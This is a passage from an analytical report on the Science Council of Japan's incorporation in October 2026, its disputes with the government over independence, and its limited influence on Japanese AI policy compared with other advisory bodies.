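The new corporation began work on 1 October 2026 (*Saitama Shimbun*, 2026). *学術会議が法人に* (2026) gives the fullest account. It appeared in *Shimbun Akahata*, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which strongly opposed the law. It reports that the corporation started with 229 members, 104 continuing their terms and 125 new. They elected Kazuto Kato, a professor emeritus at Osaka University, as president.

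The six nominees' terms had run out the day before, and no prime minister had appointed them. Kato told reporters that this was very disappointing and that the government still needed to give a convincing explanation. Diet committees in both houses had asked for one when they approved the law.

### What the law changes

| | Until 30 September 2026 | Since 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 210, retiring at 70 | Up to 250, retiring at 75, with one reappointment allowed |
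| Who appoints them | The prime minister, on the SCJ's recommendation | The SCJ |
| Money | The national treasury | A state subsidy of the amount the government considers necessary, plus any money the SCJ raises |
| Planning and review | Yearly review by outside evaluators, under the SCJ's own rules | Medium-term and yearly plans, self-evaluation, and a state evaluation committee in the Cabinet Office |
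| Audit | No auditors of its own | Auditors whom the prime minister appoints |
| Outside advice on running the SCJ | No committee required by law | One committee on management and another on choosing members |

The SCJ used a special procedure to choose the 125 new members. Mitsuishi had to consult two people designated by the prime minister about who should sit on the selection panel. They were Kohei Miyazono, a full-time member of CSTI, and Takeshi Sasaki, president of the Japan Academy, which honours distinguished scholars. Mitsuishi met them three times between July and September 2025.

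The resulting panel had 20 members. One was Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on AI policy. Another was Hideaki Shiroyama, who studies science and public policy at the University of Tokyo. The panel chose the candidates, and the SCJ's General Assembly then had to approve them. Miyazono therefore had a say in who sat on the panel but no formal vote on the SCJ's new members.

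### Independence or control?

The government says that incorporation makes the SCJ stronger. Onoda, the responsible minister at the time, told the General Assembly in April 2026 that the reform would fundamentally raise the council's independence and autonomy and so help it do its job (Science Council of Japan, *第196回総会速記録*, 2026). The best evidence for this view is that the prime minister no longer appoints the members, so no future prime minister can reject nominees as Suga did.

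Six former SCJ presidents disagree. Seigo Hirowatari, Hiroyuki Yoshikawa, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, Takashi Onishi, Juichi Yamagiwa and Takaaki Kajita issued a joint statement five days after the law passed. Japan Press Weekly (2025), an English-language outlet close to the Communist Party, reported that they deplored the law and wanted the prime minister to consult the SCJ before using any powers under it. Yamagiwa feared that the selection panel would pick only candidates who would comply with the prime minister's wishes. Hirowatari was also worried about an advisory board on military technology that the Defence Ministry set up soon after the law passed.

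*Akahata* goes further, arguing in its 2026 editorial *学術会議の法人化* that the auditors and committees let the government interfere in the SCJ's management, finances and membership, and that the main aim was an academy that would go along with military research. The editorial also criticised Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara for saying he hoped the SCJ would help turn scientific ideas into practical technology. Kihara's remark shows that the government wants the SCJ to be useful, but it is weak evidence of a plan to control the SCJ.

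Yamagiwa's fear does not seem to have come true so far. On its first day, the new membership elected a president who promised to protect the SCJ's independence and criticised the government over the six nominees. The subsidy and the evaluation committee are a more lasting concern, because a government could use them to pressure the SCJ without rejecting anyone. The upper house committee asked the government to keep auditors and evaluators from judging the academic content of the SCJ's work, but its resolution is not binding. Committees of both houses also asked for a review, after about three years, of how the law is working.

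The SCJ and the government have less to disagree about on AI than on military research. Both want Japan to make active use of AI, and the SCJ left military applications out of its recommendation. Kurohashi described that omission as a limit on the document's scope, though it might look like caution during a dispute with the government.

### Has the SCJ's standing fallen?

The government rarely asks the SCJ for advice. The SCJ answered three requests in the 2020–23 term, none of them specifically about AI, and answered no requests in the next term up to February 2026. These numbers are too small to be firm evidence of a decline. They also start in the month of Suga's refusal, so they do not show how often the government asked for advice before the dispute.

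The dispute clearly took up a lot of the SCJ's time. All six statements it issued between October 2020 and February 2026 were about its own status. A committee preparing for incorporation met 12 times between October 2025 and April 2026. Even on the day the General Assembly discussed generative AI, incorporation took up more of the meeting, filling about 38 pages of the transcript compared with 21 for AI.

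The timing was bad for the SCJ's work on AI. The SCJ issued its formal recommendation about its own future less than a month before the AI Strategy Council first met, and SCJ leaders were still defending their institution while the government made its first decisions on generative AI.

The SCJ also has a new competitor. On 17 November 2026, the government announced the Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy (ICETS), a think tank on AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech* (2026), ICETS will make policy recommendations and train specialists. Hiroyuki Ogawa, chairman of the construction equipment maker Komatsu, heads the institute, which has a staff of 10. Toshiharu Furukawa, the science and technology minister, called it "a core think tank".

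ICETS is too new and too small to have taken over any of the SCJ's work. But it fits the government's tendency to set up its own bodies instead of asking the SCJ. Earlier, when the government wanted more expertise on AI, it created the AI Strategy Council and AISI.

The SCJ has, however, continued to issue recommendations. By 5 February 2026 it had issued six in its 2023–26 term, compared with one at the same point in the previous term, when seven of the eight recommendations came out in the final two months. A seventh, on functional foods, followed later in February 2026, and in April the SCJ was still working on others about quantum technology and regional revitalisation. Issuing advice earlier gives ministries more time to use it, but these figures do not show whether they do so.

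Government bodies also still listen to the SCJ on research policy. Norio Ozaki, who headed its life sciences section, told the April 2026 assembly that several ministries and funding agencies had asked to hear about its work on research evaluation. Vice-president Saigusa said that the national science and technology plan adopted in March 2026 shared the SCJ's emphasis on stable core funding for universities, although the plan also concentrated money on priority fields. These are the SCJ's own accounts, and Saigusa did not show that the SCJ was the reason for the plan's emphasis, but they are more specific than anything the SCJ has reported about its advice on AI.

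Some effects of SCJ advice may take years to appear. Vice-president Iso told the same assembly that Japan had created its new institute for infectious diseases five years after an SCJ recommendation early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the Children and Families Agency had followed SCJ advice from more than ten years earlier. He gave no evidence that the advice led to either body. On the same timescale, the 2025 generative AI recommendation might have no visible effect until 2030 or later, by which time much of its technical content would be out of date.

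Ministers say they want more advice from the SCJ. In October 2025, Onoda called generative AI an important issue for society and hoped that members from every field would pool their knowledge. In April 2026 she again mentioned AI's rapid development and praised the SCJ's recent recommendations on carbon neutrality, food, research capacity and research evaluation. She did not mention its recommendation on generative AI, which was more than a year old by then. These were courtesy speeches at the start of meetings, and she did not commit the government to act on any of the SCJ's advice.

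Kato's election is a more promising sign. In his speech before the vote, he named AI, along with the environment, population, disasters and security, among the issues that need ethical and social analysis as well as scientific knowledge. He said an academy of all fields had an advantage on such issues. He had made much the same argument about AI a year earlier, as an ordinary member.

But Kato may need time to turn this into advice. In April 2026, Iso said the designers of the SCJ's new website had assumed that hardly any recommendations would appear in the first year after incorporation. Unless the SCJ makes an exception for AI, it is unlikely to issue its next recommendation on the subject before late 2027.

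### Was the SCJ's role already small?

The SCJ played only a small part in AI policy even before Suga refused the six nominees. Other councils produced the government's AI strategies and principles of 2017 and 2019.

The Engineering Academy of Japan, a private academy that takes no government money, sees a wider problem. In *三年間の自己総括* (2024), a review of its own work with politicians, it wrote that the Diet and scientists' organisations had never met regularly to exchange views, and that Japan had no settled system for experts to advise the government. The lack of such a system gave some people the impression early in the Covid-19 pandemic that infectious disease specialists were deciding government policy.

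The academy compared Japan with two countries where such links are routine. In the United States, advising the federal government is part of the National Academies' job, and a programme places about 30 researchers a year in Congress. In Britain, the Royal Society responds when parliamentary committees ask for evidence.

The Engineering Academy had an interest in saying this, because it was running a programme to fill the gap. But it set up that programme in July 2020, three months before Suga's refusal, so the dispute cannot have caused the problem the Academy described.

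The programme also shows that politicians were willing to listen to an academy on AI. In *進む科学者集団のAI活用議論*, the science journalist Koiwai (2023) described a meeting at the Diet on 6 June 2023 where Engineering Academy researchers discussed generative AI with seven members of the LDP and its coalition partner, Komeito. The academy had started its project on the use of AI in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Keitaro Ohno, one of the LDP members, said the discussion would have been even better before ChatGPT came out.

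These parties later voted for the SCJ law, and the meeting took place less than two months after the SCJ's formal recommendation. They may have been more comfortable with an academy that was not in a dispute with the government. But the SCJ had no general advice on generative AI to offer them at that point. The Engineering Academy's access does not prove influence either, since Koiwai's account does not connect the meeting with any later decision on AI.

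The most likely explanation is that the SCJ started from a weak position and the dispute then made it harder to catch up. When the Diet committees approved the SCJ law, they asked the SCJ to consider making recommendations to the legislature. This could help by creating the kind of link that the Engineering Academy found missing.

### What outside observers say

The most direct outside assessment comes from the SCJ's six external evaluators. Their chair, the engineer Tojiro Aoyama, presented their findings to the General Assembly in April 2026. They judged the SCJ's advice timely and appropriate, but found it came in too many forms for the public to follow.

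The evaluators thought that advice on subjects such as generative AI was important, and suggested that the SCJ look broadly at what the technology means for human society. Members had felt that something similar was missing from the 2025 recommendation. The evaluators also wanted the SCJ to show how its advice affects policy. Aoyama said that incorporation was the decisive moment for whether the SCJ could run itself independently, and hoped that it and the government could maintain "appropriate tension".

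This is a friendly review. The evaluators worked mainly from the SCJ's own account of its activities, and two of the six also sat on the panel that selected its new members. They assessed how well the SCJ was working but did not assess how much notice the government took of it.

The government's expert panel called its December 2024 report *Aiming for the World's Best National Academy*, and Onoda later used the same phrase to explain the purpose of incorporation. The panel's work cannot settle whether the SCJ needed to leave the state, because the government had decided on the separation a year before the final report.

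The SCJ seems to have kept its standing abroad despite its troubles at home, since foreign academies still treat it as a partner. The presidents or other representatives of the British, French, German and American academies met its leaders in Kyoto in October 2025 to discuss its work. They agreed that scientific advisers should give society options and evidence instead of a single correct answer, and should work faster without losing quality. At the SCJ's suggestion, the French hosts planned a similar session for all seven G7 academies in May 2026.

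Few commentators discuss the SCJ and AI together. The former presidents' reported criticisms and *Akahata*'s editorial are about independence and military research, and neither mentions AI. Those who write about AI tend to leave out the SCJ. Ichikawa's table omits it, as does Koiwai's article, which is about scientists' organisations and AI. These are only a few examples, and Koiwai was writing 20 months before the SCJ published its recommendation. Research on scientific advice may well contain more, but the evaluators' brief comments are the closest so far to an outside judgement of the SCJ's work on AI.
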